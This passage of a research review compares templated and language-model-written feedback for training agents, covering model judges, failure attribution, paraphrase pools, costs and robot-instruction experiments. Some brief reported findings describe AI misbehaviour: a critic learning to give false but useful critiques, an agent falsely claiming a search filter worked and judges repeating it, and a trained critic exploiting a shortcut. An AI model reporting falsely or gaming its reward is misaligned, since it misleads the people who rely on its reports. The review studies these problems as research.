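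This reward measures whether a critique is useful, not whether it is true. If "the lettuce is dirty because it fell on the floor" gets the agent to the sink, the critic will learn to produce it even if it is false. Polezhaev and colleagues point out a related problem with tasks that need no interaction, such as a self-contained maths question. The critic's best strategy there may be to solve the problem and give the agent the answer to copy.

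### Coded rules inside "LLM-generated" feedback

Many of these systems depend more on hand-written rules and coded checks than the phrase "LLM-generated feedback" suggests. Paraphrase pools are the clearest case. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses "critique" for both model-written critiques and a fixed string that reports whether a solution is correct. In MINT's cubic equation example, a coded check caught the error that GPT-4 had praised. Language Feedback Models judge text that templates produced, so if CLIP mistakes a white van for a bus, GPT-4 judges the agent's route from a description that wrongly includes a bus.

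A programmer can also write rules into the prompt. Zeng and colleagues give their shopping critic a list of eight kinds of mistake, with a remedy for each. For example, if the agent clicks "Buy Now" before choosing a required size, the critic should tell it to click the right size. They instruct the critic to approve anything that isn't clearly on the list. This is very close to Rule Feedback in BabyAI, except that a language model checks the conditions and phrases the reason. The model can recognise a "look-alike" product, which would be hard to define in code, but its coverage still depends largely on what the programmer thought to include.

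In the customer-service tasks, Zeng and colleagues measured how much such instructions matter. They reduced the detailed guidance to little more than a question asking whether the step was a mistake, but kept the reference actions. Success fell by 6.5 points for the weakest agent, 2.1 for another, and not at all for the third. The critic still worked without most of its instructions, but it depended heavily on the benchmark's reference solutions.

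## Which source covers more, and at what cost in accuracy and money?

A source of feedback can cover more situations, more facts or more wordings than another. Suppose an agent tries a red key in a blue door. A source covers this situation if it produces any message about the attempt. It covers more facts if it can add that the blue key is two rooms back, and more wordings if it can express the same facts in different ways.

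| Source | Situations | Facts | Wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Those with a coded condition | Those the sentence or its slots include | One per template |
| Template with a paraphrase pool | The same | The same | As many as the pool holds |
| Prompted language model | Any that the prompt describes | Any the model infers, rightly or wrongly | No fixed limit, but much repetition |

A paraphrase pool adds wordings without covering more situations. If each of the 22 templates of McCallum and colleagues had 20 rewordings, there would be 440 templates, but the agent would still get "No feedback available." when it drops a ball one cell short of the box.

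Coded conditions can cover a lot when a program can read the state. *OpenComputer* (2026) is a set of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with a program that checks each result. Its developers set aside only 17 other tasks because code couldn't fully check them. One requirement that is hard to check in code is that an arrow in a diagram visibly joins two particular boxes. But the developers favoured tasks with a reliable check, and their checks examine only the final result. Feedback on every action needs conditions for everything that can happen along the way.

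### Adding one action and one property

Suppose BabyAI gains a push action, which moves the object in front of the agent one cell further away. Every ball, box and key also becomes either light or heavy. The agent can push any of them but can pick up only the light ones. To keep feedback at its previous standard, a programmer needs about six new rules, each with its own template:

| Action | Condition | Template |
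|---|---|---|
| Push | The agent is facing a wall | "You can't push the wall." |
| Push | The cell in front is empty | "There's nothing in front of you to push." |
| Push | The agent is facing a door | "You can't push doors." |
| Push | Something is directly behind the object | "You can't push the {object} because something is behind it." |
| Pick up | The object in front is heavy | "The {object} is too heavy to pick up." |
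| Push | The goal object is now next to its target | "You've completed {a part of} your task by pushing {goal} next to {target}." |

That takes the list from 22 rules to 28. The programmer must also add weight to the object descriptions, which raises their number from 24 to 42 (doors have no weight). If the agent is already carrying something when it tries to pick up a heavy ball, two rules apply, so the programmer has to choose which message the agent gets.

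The rule in the last row is easy to forget. McCallum and colleagues' rule for putting one object next to another applies only to the drop action. Without the new rule, an agent that pushed the yellow ball up to the green box would reach its goal and receive "No feedback available." With $a$ actions and $p$ properties, the programmer has to consider $a \times p$ combinations, even though most of them need no rule.

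A prompted model needs only a sentence or two explaining pushing and weight, and no new code if the program that describes the grid in words already includes every property. The model could then comment on situations that the six rules miss. If the agent pushes a heavy ball into a corner, the move is legal and no rule applies, but a model might give true and useful feedback such as "You can't get behind that ball to push it out now."

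If the ball were light, the same comment would be false, because the agent could pick it up. The model might also generate advice to pull the ball, as a person would with a real one, although the agent has no pull action. Either wrong comment would sound as sensible as a correct one.

### How each source goes wrong

Templates often fail because none of their conditions covers the agent's mistake. The agent then gets the same message as it would after a harmless move, so it misses a lesson without learning anything false.

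A mistaken rule does more harm. In McCallum and colleagues' printed list, the condition for "You can't open {object type}s" covers every object except a box. Other rules in the list treat doors as objects, so if the code uses the same condition, an agent would receive the false message "That won't work here. You can't open doors." every time it opened an unlocked door. The mistake may exist only in the printed list.

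*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such mistakes occur when coded rules check whether an agent has succeeded. It compared the verdicts of the rules supplied with each set of tasks against expert labels for 1,302 recorded attempts at tasks on websites. When the rules marked an attempt as successful, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time (the rules' precision), but the rules recognised only 55.9% of the real successes (their recall). One rule rejected the correct answer, Acadia National Park, because the agent had put the name in a full sentence. A template attached to that rule would have given the agent feedback that its answer was wrong.

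Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 attempts that coded checks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of cases the check had rejected a valid result, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. None of the 24 verdicts from WorkArena, where a program reads records in business software, was clearly wrong. OSWorld's checks similarly read the state of desktop software, yet they rejected valid results in 14.0% of cases because they missed alternative solutions.

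Many mistakes in coded checks are easy to correct. *OpenComputer* compared its checks with a reference evaluation on 450 simple tasks and traced 76 disagreements to errors in the checks. An automatic repair procedure fixed 68 of them within three rounds.

Language models fail differently, by making fluent false statements. In an example from Lù and colleagues, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent added the right cereal to the cart but never paid, yet the model judge wrote that it "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal. In another case, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed that the filter had worked, and the judge repeated the claim. Nothing in the wording shows that these statements are false, and a programmer can't fix the mistakes by correcting one line.

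### How well do models judge success?

None of the 12 model judges that Lù and colleagues tested reached 70% precision, so more than three in ten of the attempts each judge marked as successful had failed. Their recall was much better than that of the coded rules. GPT-4o, the most precise judge, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. The model judge therefore overestimated one agent's success rate, while the rules underestimated it. On one set of web tasks, the agent, which was built on GPT-4o, succeeded 42.3% of the time according to the experts, compared with 50.0% for the model judge and 25.6% for the rules.

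*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which removed most of the false successes. It prompts a model to write the success criteria before seeing the attempt, because a model that writes and applies criteria in a single step adapts them to what the agent did. It then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and gives them more weight than the agent's account. On two sets of web tasks, it passed only 1% and 8% of the attempts that people had marked as failures. It agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

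But it also rejected 32% and 31% of the successful attempts. So even a careful model judge made errors rather like those of coded rules, giving little false praise but missing many successes. It also required about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, so using a model didn't save the programmer much work.

A stronger model alone was not enough to make a judge accurate. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in an older judge, the share of failures it passed fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

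*OpenComputer* compares coded checks with a model judge on 120 tasks. The coded checks matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the model judge matched it on 95. Both used the same list of requirements, but the code read the application's state while the model worked from screenshots and the agent's record of its actions. A screenshot can look almost right when, for example, the agent has typed two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. The gap may therefore come more from what each evaluator could see than from how well the model reasons.

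Models can also flag far too many faults. In *PROBE* (2026), a model judged whether agents had broken policies that require some interpretation. It flagged violations in 77% of 207 cases, whereas people found them in 20%. Roughly three in four of its flags (121) were false, and it missed four violations. Used as feedback, the false flags would discourage acceptable behaviour, and the harm would depend on how well the learner tolerates false feedback.

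### Can a model find the step that went wrong?

To be accurate, feedback must address the right action. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested methods for finding the decisive error in 184 failed attempts by teams of agents. They defined this error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time.

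Giving GPT-4o the correct answer to the agents' task sometimes helped it find the right step. In attempts of at most ten steps, it found the right step 25.5% of the time when it had the answer and read the log one step at a time. Without the answer, its best score was 16.6%, worse than the 19.1% expected from picking a step at random. In longer attempts by a hand-built team, GPT-4o stayed below 9% with each of three basic methods, with or without the answer, and OpenAI's o1 reached 13.8%.

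Newer models do better, but not dramatically. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in failed attempts by single agents, then asked six models to find it. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested three models on a text game in which researchers had deliberately caused one error per attempt.

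| Study | Type of attempt | Length | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Hand-built team of agents | 5–130 steps | At best 12.3% (GPT-4o) and 13.8% (o1) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Software repair | 28 steps on average | 7.2–26.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Computer use through a terminal | 33 steps on average | 22.7–32.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Analysis of biological data | 10 steps on average | 36.8–63.2% |
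| Xu and Gao | Text game with planted errors | 30 steps | 56.3–58.8% |

Models often come close to identifying the step where an agent made a mistake. On software repair, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of attempts and came within three steps in 48.7%. That may be enough for a developer looking for a bug, but in feedback on each action, being three steps late means approving the mistake and criticising a later action.

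The models also made different kinds of errors when they only had to decide whether a software attempt had failed. GPT-5.5 caught 82.0% of failures, but about two in five of the attempts it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 31.7% of failures. As a source of feedback, GPT-5.5 would often criticise good work, while Claude Opus 4.6 would miss most failures, much like a set of templates with too few rules. Newer models have replaced both, so current scores may be higher.

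People don't always agree on the faulty step either. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), kappa was 0.91 for customer-service attempts averaging 29 steps but 0.67 for software attempts averaging 120. *AlphaDiana* (2026) compared a model's labels for the kinds of error in an attempt with people's labels. The model agreed with people 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.54, about as well as two people agreed with each other. So models can be as consistent as people at naming a kind of error but still be poor at finding where it happened.

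Most of these tests let the model read the whole attempt, but live feedback can draw only on what has happened so far. Xu and Gao also ran a test in which the model sees one turn at a time and must raise an alarm at the first mistake. GPT-4.1 raised its first alarm at the right turn in 50.3% of 163 failures, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 60.7%. On the 55 failures that arose naturally, both scored 54.5%.

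### Can training make a better critic?

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 attempts with every step labelled as right or wrong. Scout found the first mistake in an attempt more accurately than much larger models did. They also used it to choose the best of several attempts by the same agent, which raised success on terminal tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%.

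Xu and Gao show how such training can go wrong. In their text game, the software that planted the errors also left the agent's reasoning blank after each one. Small models trained on these attempts found the error 99.7–100% of the time. But when Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning, accuracy fell by 31 to 36 points for the larger model and by 98 to 99 points for the smaller. The models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped. A simple classifier that saw only the words in one step at a time found every error.

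*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes finding errors in single-agent attempts as nearly saturated on the benchmark that includes this game. Xu and Gao's results give reason to doubt that high scores there reflect an ability to diagnose mistakes. Scout is less exposed to this problem because it learned from naturally occurring failures. It also worked on scientific tasks absent from its training.

### Is model-written feedback really varied?

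A language model tends to use only a few of the many possible ways to phrase a comment. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave language models open-ended requests and found that each model repeated itself and that different models gave very similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river and less often to a weaver. Mixing several models may therefore add less variety than expected.

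They did not study feedback, but feedback seems likely to have the same problem, since "tell the agent it walked into a wall" leaves less room for invention than a metaphor does. A paraphrase pool has a small advantage because a programmer can ask for 20 rewordings in one request, so the model can avoid repeating itself. A model commenting on a live episode usually can't see its comments on other episodes.

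Prompts also make the content more uniform. The people in Sumers and colleagues' experiment mostly gave praise or criticism and rarely told the learner what it should have done. Zeng and colleagues' critic, by contrast, gives a reason and a corrected action every time it finds a mistake. This feedback probably teaches better, but it does not closely resemble how people comment.

### What does a million steps of feedback cost?

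The cost of $N$ calls to a model is

$$C = N\,(n_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}),$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of tokens (word fragments) that the model reads and writes per call, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token. Prices vary widely between models, so the estimates below assume round figures of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written.

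Our example is a million steps, divided into 20,000 episodes of 50 steps. We assume that each prompt for a comment has 1,000 tokens of instructions and current state, plus 100 tokens for each step of history. We also assume that a comment on a step is 40 tokens long and a comment on an episode is 200. For the pool, we assume 20 rewordings of each of 22 templates, with 25 tokens per rewording and 200 tokens per request.

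| Design | Model calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase pool | 22 | 4,400 | 11,000 | $0.06 |
| One comment per episode | 20,000 | 120 million | 4 million | $140 |
| One comment per step, current state only | 1 million | 1 billion | 40 million | $1,200 |
| One comment per step, with full history | 1 million | 3.55 billion | 40 million | $3,750 |

The history is expensive because the model rereads it at every step. At 100 tokens per step, 50 steps require reading $100 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 50) = 127{,}500$ tokens, compared with 5,000 for reading the history once. Zhang and colleagues measured a similar effect, with 17,106 tokens used when the model read the whole log at once and 87,720 when it read step by step. Combining the two methods used 149,177 tokens and still found the faulty step only 12.3% of the time.

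Figures from the research group Epoch AI suggest that these estimates are of the right order of magnitude. *AI Is Getting Cheaper Faster than Any Other Transformative Technology* (2026) reports that the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. At those rates, the cost of a million calls would have fallen from $300,000 to $400.

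That was an unusually steep fall. Epoch AI estimated that, across benchmarks, the cost of reaching a given score has been dropping about 13-fold a year. After one year at that rate, the $1,200 job would cost about $92 with a model of the same quality. Price is therefore becoming a weak reason to avoid calling a model at every step, but the calls still take time. A million one-second calls would take over 11 days unless many episodes ran in parallel.

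In practice, researchers can check only a small sample of model-written feedback. At ten seconds per sentence, a person could read all 440 rewordings in about 73 minutes, but a million comments would take nearly 2,800 hours. Checking whether a comment is true may take longer than reading it. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent 84 hours diagnosing 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure.

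### What happens when the model changes?

Templates and stored paraphrases are text files, so another researcher can use exactly the same ones years later, but a company-hosted model may change or disappear. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 and kept the judge's method, the judge went from lenient to strict. If a provider made a similar change during training, the agent would get different feedback for the same behaviour.

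Researchers can also lose track of which model they used. Dong and colleagues used a Claude Sonnet model as one of their annotators, but their saved files don't record the exact version. Zhang and colleagues had to reword their prompt for OpenAI's o1 because OpenAI's system flagged the original as a violation of its usage rules.

Using a model with downloadable weights avoids unannounced changes. Another solution is to save every comment with the step that prompted it. This preserves all the feedback for offline training, where the episodes are already fixed. An agent that explores for itself will reach states the saved comments don't cover, so someone will have to run the model again.

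## Does more varied feedback make agents learn better?

In the cost example above, a pool of paraphrases came to about six cents, so even a small improvement in learning would justify the expense. Xi and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether varied wording helps. They kept the content of the feedback the same and varied its wording, which raised their agents' scores by about as much as adding feedback had. But GPT-4 wrote both the varied training sentences and the comments that agents received during the tests, which makes the result harder to interpret.

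### Four environments and five agents

The training episodes come from an agent that follows an expert's policy with some random errors. A program compares each action with the expert's to produce hindsight feedback and turns the expert's next choice into foresight feedback. With GPT-4's pool, the hindsight template "You have gone to the wrong direction" might become "You seem to be heading away from the right route", and the foresight template "Turn back" might become "Make a 180-degree turn right now."

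The random errors affect 10–20% of each episode. The expert's policy then recovers from them, so the recordings show how to correct a mistake. When the errors affected more than 50%, the trained agents also started to learn the bad behaviour.

| Environment | Task | Templates (hindsight + foresight) | Rewordings per template | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HomeGrid | Find and move objects in a house, open bins | 20 + 9 | 70 | 100 |
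| ALFWorld | Clean, heat and put away objects in a text game | 4 + 4 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Messenger | Fetch a message and deliver it while avoiding enemies | 4 + 4 | 80 | 20,000 |
| MetaWorld | Use a robot arm to put a wrench on a peg | 2 + 6 | 180 | 10,000 |

(An appendix to the paper gives 10,000 episodes for Messenger and 20,000 for MetaWorld, so one of the two lists probably has them the wrong way round. The ALFWorld templates come from LLF-Bench.)

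In each environment, Xi and colleagues trained five versions of their modified Decision Transformer: with no feedback, with hindsight templates, with foresight templates, with both, and with both in GPT-4's varied wording. They tested each agent in five runs of 100 episodes, on the kinds of task it had trained on but with new layouts. The score is the average reward. A completed task earns 1, and sub-goals in HomeGrid and ALFWorld earn partial credit.

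During these tests, every agent received GPT-4's live rewordings of the coded facts, including the agent that had trained without any language.

### The scores

Agents trained without language scored an average of 37.95 across the four environments, with scores multiplied by 100. Agents trained on both hindsight and foresight templates scored 47.81, and those trained on GPT-4's pool of rewordings scored 57.95. So the templates added 9.86 points and the rewording another 10.14. Agents trained on both kinds of template also did better than those trained on only one.

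A smaller experiment in HomeGrid suggests when hindsight is useful. Xi and colleagues put two agents in the same state, forced each to make a mistake, and compared what they did next with the expert's action. The agent trained on hindsight templates did better than the no-language agent after a step in the wrong direction (46.2% against 37.6%) and after wrongly picking up or dropping an object (41.8% against 37.4%). It did only slightly better after choosing the wrong way to open a bin (24.8% against 23.5%). If turning left was wrong, turning right is a good guess, but a bin might need the agent to press a pedal, lift the lid or grasp it, so ruling out one option still leaves two.

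Messenger was the exception. The agent trained without language did surprisingly well there, and agents trained on only hindsight templates or only foresight templates did not beat it. When Xi and colleagues replaced the templates with GPT-4's rewordings, agents trained on either kind of feedback alone beat it.

### New tasks, missing feedback and bad advice

Xi and colleagues also tested how quickly agents could pick up a new task. They trained agents on some tasks, then gave them 5, 10 or 20 example episodes of another. In MetaWorld, for instance, an agent that had learned to put a wrench on a peg had to learn to hammer a nail. In Messenger, the new task reversed the order of the two goals. Agents trained on both hindsight and foresight needed only 5 or 10 examples to do about as well as the others did with 20. With 20 examples in Messenger, the scores were:

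| Feedback in the original training | Score on the new task |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0 |
| Hindsight | 37.8 |
| Foresight | 46.4 |
| Both | 60.8 |

These gains are large, but they come from the content of the feedback. Every agent that trained with language used the GPT-4 pool, so the experiment has no template-trained agent for comparison. All the agents also received both kinds of feedback while learning the new task, but only those in the last row had already trained with both.

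In another test, agents trained on the pool received feedback only at randomly chosen steps. Their scores rose steadily in all four environments as the feedback became more frequent. With no feedback, they still did about as well as the no-language agents, and better in some environments. In *FOSSIL*, by contrast, the performance of agents trained on language alone collapsed when the language was removed. However, Xi and colleagues' agents also had a desired return to guide them, and the *FOSSIL* agents that had numerical rewards as well as language kept most of their performance without the language too.

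When Xi and colleagues gave the agents irrelevant or misleading comments at every step, naming the wrong actions or objects, the agents surprisingly still did about as well as those trained without language. The paper calls the scores comparable in one passage, but in another it says the agents still came out ahead. The test can't show whether varied wording was the reason, because it again included no template-trained agent. An agent trained only on templates might have ignored misleading comments just as well, or better, if it couldn't understand them.

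### Better learning, or a better match with the test?

The 10.14-point gain from rewording is hard to explain by content, because the rewordings contain no new facts about the task and the same comparison with the expert determines which message the agent gets. GPT-4 occasionally changed the meaning slightly, as when it turned "You are making mistakes for not opening your gripper" into a sentence about the gripper closing.

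But GPT-4 also wrote the test comments, so an agent trained on the pool had already seen hundreds of GPT-4's sentences, while an agent trained on templates was reading its phrasing for the first time. The pool might have improved the agent's understanding of the task, or it might only have prepared the agent for the way GPT-4 writes. Xi and colleagues favour the second explanation in Messenger. They say that agents trained on only one kind of template failed there because they couldn't extract the information from varied sentences during the test.

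However, an appendix contains a test that goes some way towards settling the matter for HomeGrid. Each agent received the same type of language in the test as in training, so the template-trained agent got templates and the pool-trained agent got sentences from the pool. These are the scores, with the missing combinations marked:

| Trained on | Tested with templates | Tested with the pool | Tested with live GPT-4 comments |
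|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 32.5 | Not reported | 28.5 |
| GPT-4's pool | Not reported | 47.2 | 44.2 |

Giving the template-trained agent its own templates only reduced the pool-trained agent's lead from 15.7 points to 14.7. If unfamiliar wording were the main problem, this should have closed most of the gap. So in HomeGrid, most of the benefit of varied feedback seems to be real.

This result comes from only one environment, though, the one with by far the fewest training episodes, and the appendix doesn't report how much the scores varied between runs. Switching from live comments to stored sentences probably changed the amount of feedback as well as the wording, because GPT-4 could leave out the hindsight or say nothing. More frequent feedback helps, so some of the template-trained agent's four-point improvement may have come from receiving more of it.

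It's also unclear why an agent would learn more from 70 ways of saying "turn back" than from one. Xi and colleagues think that varied language helps the agent understand the task better. Another possibility is that the variety just prevents memorisation. With 100 episodes and one fixed sentence per message, the agent can memorise which embedding goes with which action in which room. Rewording the message changes its embedding slightly each time, much as cropping and rotating photographs stops an image classifier from memorising them. If that is the reason, the benefit should shrink as the number of episodes grows, and adding random noise to the embeddings might work as well as rewording the messages with GPT-4.

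A few extra experiments would help to separate these explanations:

| Extra test | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Test the pool-trained agent with templates | If it still beats the template-trained agent, which is used to them, it has learned the task better |
| Test the template-trained agent with the pool | The cost of unfamiliar wording, without GPT-4 deciding when to speak |
| Train an agent on one GPT-4 rewording per template | Whether GPT-4's style helps even without variety |
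| Train an agent on templates with random noise added to their embeddings | Whether the variety has to be meaningful |
| Test both agents with comments from people or another model | Whether the benefit extends beyond GPT-4's phrasing |

The tests in the top two rows need no new training, since the agents and sentences already exist. Repeating these tests in Messenger would be especially useful because the mismatch seems to have mattered most there.

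The last row matters because no people gave feedback in any of these experiments. Xi and colleagues used GPT-4 instead because recruiting people is expensive, and they acknowledge that it may miss idioms, dialects and cultural references. A model can also miss problems that a person would notice. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) had a person watch a robot fail and describe the problem in one sentence, which a language model converted into a small adjustment to the robot's movements. These corrections fixed some failing tasks. When a vision-language model (one that processes images as well as text) watched the same failures and wrote the sentences, it fixed none in up to ten attempts. Kwon and colleagues suspect that people have a better sense of how far and when the robot should move. GPT-4's task was easier in Xi and colleagues' tests because it received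 the true state and a verdict on each action.

### RACER: more detail from the same writer

If rewording the same facts helps, adding facts might help more. *RACER* (Dai, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared short and detailed messages for a robot arm, both written by GPT-4-turbo. The short ones, such as "move left", averaged about 4 words, and the detailed ones about 18. A detailed message could include what had gone wrong, a description of the target object, which way and how much to move, and the expected result. *RACER* isn't an independent check on Xi and colleagues' paper, because both came from the same university and two people worked on both.

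Dai and colleagues call these messages instructions, but the messages depend on what the robot has just done, so they work as hindsight and foresight feedback. A program created examples of failure by shifting the gripper at important moments in recorded demonstrations, such as just before it grasped an object. The original action then served as the correction. Dai and colleagues discarded attempts that failed completely, which left 10,159 episodes.

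GPT-4-turbo's prompt included the true positions of the objects, the type of failure and a templated description of how the gripper had moved. Dai and colleagues supplied this information because language models tend to make things up when they have only the raw numbers. The detailed messages therefore contain more facts than the short ones, but coded checks, rather than GPT-4-turbo, established many of those facts.

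At test time, a smaller vision-language model watches the robot and writes a message at each step, and the robot's policy acts on it. These are the average success rates on 18 simulated tasks, such as closing a jar and stacking cups:

| Messages in training | Messages in the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 66.3% |
| Detailed | Short | 69.9% |
| Detailed | Detailed | 70.2% |

The middle row is the kind of test that Xi and colleagues' experiment lacks. When tested with short messages, the policy trained on detailed messages did better than the policy trained on short ones, so a better match between training and test can't explain its advantage. Nearly all of the benefit came from having the detail during training rather than during the test. The gain is modest, at 3.6 points, but it is larger than the 1.1-point spread that Dai and colleagues report for their main result across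 five random seeds. The policy did far worse with no messages in the test.

The difference was much bigger on a real robot, which attempted four tasks 10 times each:

| Messages in training | Successes out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Short | 13 |
| Detailed, without an analysis of failures | 25 |
| Detailed | 29 |

Policies trained with short messages or none often repeated the same behaviour whatever the task, such as reaching for a drawer handle when they were supposed to push buttons. Dai and colleagues think detailed language discourages this overfitting, an explanation similar to the memorisation one for HomeGrid. The analysis of failures is the clearest example of hindsight in these messages, but leaving it out led to only four fewer successes, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the descriptions of where to go and what to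 do there.

In one of the simulated tests, people could replace the model's messages with their own, which were often short. They did so at 24% of steps, and success rose from 70.2% to 80.1%. The policy could evidently follow people's wording, and many of its remaining failures came from bad advice.

RACER also beat RVT, the robot policy it builds on, by 70.2% to 62.9%. The gap was wider when the goal changed partway through a task (60% against 9%) and on four unfamiliar tasks (47% against 16%). But RVT had no messages to guide it, no examples of recovery and a weaker language encoder, so these figures don't measure the effect of detail.

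RACER also does not compare templates with model-written feedback. The prompt to GPT-4-turbo already contained templated descriptions of the gripper's movement, and training a policy directly on them would have shown whether the model's rewriting helped. Longer messages also have more varied vocabulary, so some of the apparent benefit of detail could come from variety.

### Later experiments with robots

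Several experiments from 2026 varied the detail or wording of robots' instructions. They are weaker evidence about feedback, but they help separate the effects of detail and wording.

More detail doesn't always help, and the kind of detail matters. In *How to Instruct Your Robot*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model describe existing robot demonstrations in four ways: the robot's movements, the layout of the scene, the position of the arm, and the reason for the action. Adding descriptions of movement raised success at sliding a dishwasher rack from 38% to 75%, but raised the average over 17 kitchen tasks only from 44% to 46%. Descriptions of the arm's position and of reasons were much less useful on these tasks. Choosing the best type of description for each task after seeing the results would have given an average of 52%, though picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates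 that figure.

Detail that appears only in the test may have no effect. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), robots told to "pick up the pan by the handle" did about as well as those told to "pick up the pan". Detail can also harm performance, even when policies have been trained on it. *RoboInF* (2026) trained robot policies on detailed commands and then steered them with such commands as they worked. On a measure stricter than task success alone, these policies did worse on average than policies that received only the task instruction.

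Paraphrasing instructions helped little on its own in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method gives failed attempts a new instruction that matches what the robot did. If a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts tape there instead, a vision-language model relabels the attempt as a success at "put the tape in the bowl". This made training about five times as efficient. As a control, Xu and colleagues paraphrased the original instruction without changing the reward, and this improved only slightly on ordinary reinforcement learning.

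But that control was a hard test for paraphrases. The learning algorithm compares attempts at the same task, so when they all fail, they all get the same reward and the robot learns nothing, no matter how the instruction is worded. Xi and colleagues' agents imitate recorded actions instead, so they learn from every step.

The most informative follow-up is by Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, who varied detail and wording both separately and together. All their policies trained on the same demonstrations for the same number of steps. For finer detail, they added labels for individual movements, such as reaching for an apple or lifting it. For variety, they described each segment in four formats, including a terse "Put the apple in the bowl" and a chatty "Take the apple out of the cabinet and pop it into the bowl". The table shows success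 rates on ten long kitchen tasks, with instructions either from a hand-written plan or from Anthropic's Fable 5:

| Language in training | Hand-written plan | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Task and subtask labels | 41.7% | 40.2% |
| Varied formats | 42.5% | 40.6% |
| Finer detail | 45.6% | 44.0% |
| Finer detail in varied formats | 51.7% | 48.5% |

Varied formats alone added less than one point, but they added 4.5 to 6.1 points to policies that already had the finer detail. These results suggest that wording can matter, but that a pool of paraphrases won't improve every set of templates by ten points. The formats also differ in more than wording, since the chatty version mentions the cabinet and the terse one doesn't.

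Kim and colleagues also had Fable 5 reword the instructions from three models. Rewording changed success rates by at most 0.9 percentage points for policies trained only on varied formats, and by up to 4.2 points for those trained only on subtask labels. But the 4.2-point drop was ten episodes out of 240 in a single training run, and the same policy's success rate changed by only 1.3 and 0.4 points with instructions from the other two models. A policy trained on one style of instruction already handled rewording fairly well, at least when a language model did the rewording.

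## Do agents trained on templates understand what people write?

Language models did almost all the rewording in the experiments above. People misspell words, leave things out and refer to objects in ways never found in templates. A fairer test is to train an agent on synthetic language and then give it sentences that people wrote, or at least words it has never seen.

Most studies of this kind concern instructions, and their results only partly carry over to feedback. An agent that can't tell that "grab the ball" means "pick up the ball" will also struggle with "you should have grabbed the ball", so findings about unfamiliar words should apply to both. But feedback often depends on what the agent has just done. An agent can't interpret "Not that one" unless it knows which one it chose, and few instructions depend on earlier actions in this way. But misreading the instruction usually ruins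 the episode, while an agent that misreads one comment still has its instruction, its observations and the next comment. Success rates with human instructions are therefore a poor guide to those with human feedback.

### How a pretrained encoder can help

An agent trained only on "pick up a yellow ball" may respond correctly to "grab the yellow ball", because a pretrained encoder should give the two sentences similar embeddings.

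Marzoev, Madden and colleagues (2020), in *Unnatural Language Processing*, turn this into an explicit step. Before the agent sees a human sentence $x$, a program replaces it with the closest sentence that the templates can produce:

$$\pi(x) = \arg\min_{\tilde{x} \in \tilde{\mathcal{X}}} \ \delta\big(e(x),\, e(\tilde{x})\big).$$

Here $\tilde{\mathcal{X}}$ is the set of synthetic sentences, $e$ gives a sentence's embedding, and $\delta$ is the cosine distance between two embeddings. This replacement is called projection. It works only if some synthetic sentence means the same as the human one. Otherwise, the formula still returns the nearest sentence, which may mean something else.

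### Early tests with instructions

*ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) tested only unfamiliar words. Its agent learned from failed attempts much as Xu and colleagues' robots did, except that a program wrote the new instruction, such as "Go to blue torch". The agent worked in a 3D environment based on the game *Doom* and read its instructions through a frozen sentence encoder. It succeeded in 80% of episodes with the instructions it had trained on, and in 66% when Chan and colleagues replaced one word in each instruction with a synonym.

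People wrote the test sentences for Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020), in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*. Their agent trained in a simulated 3D room on commands of the form "Put a mug on the tray". The writers saw one red object and either a white bed or a white tray, and had to ask somebody to put the first on the second without mentioning colours. They produced commands such as "Keep the cup in atub". The templates used 19 different words and the human commands used 180. These are some of the success rates, as percentages, where random putting would score 17%:

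| How the agent reads commands | Templates | Both nouns replaced by synonyms | Human commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level network, no pretraining | 99 | 3 | 36 |
| Word-piece network, no pretraining, typing errors in training | 97 | 13 | 56 |
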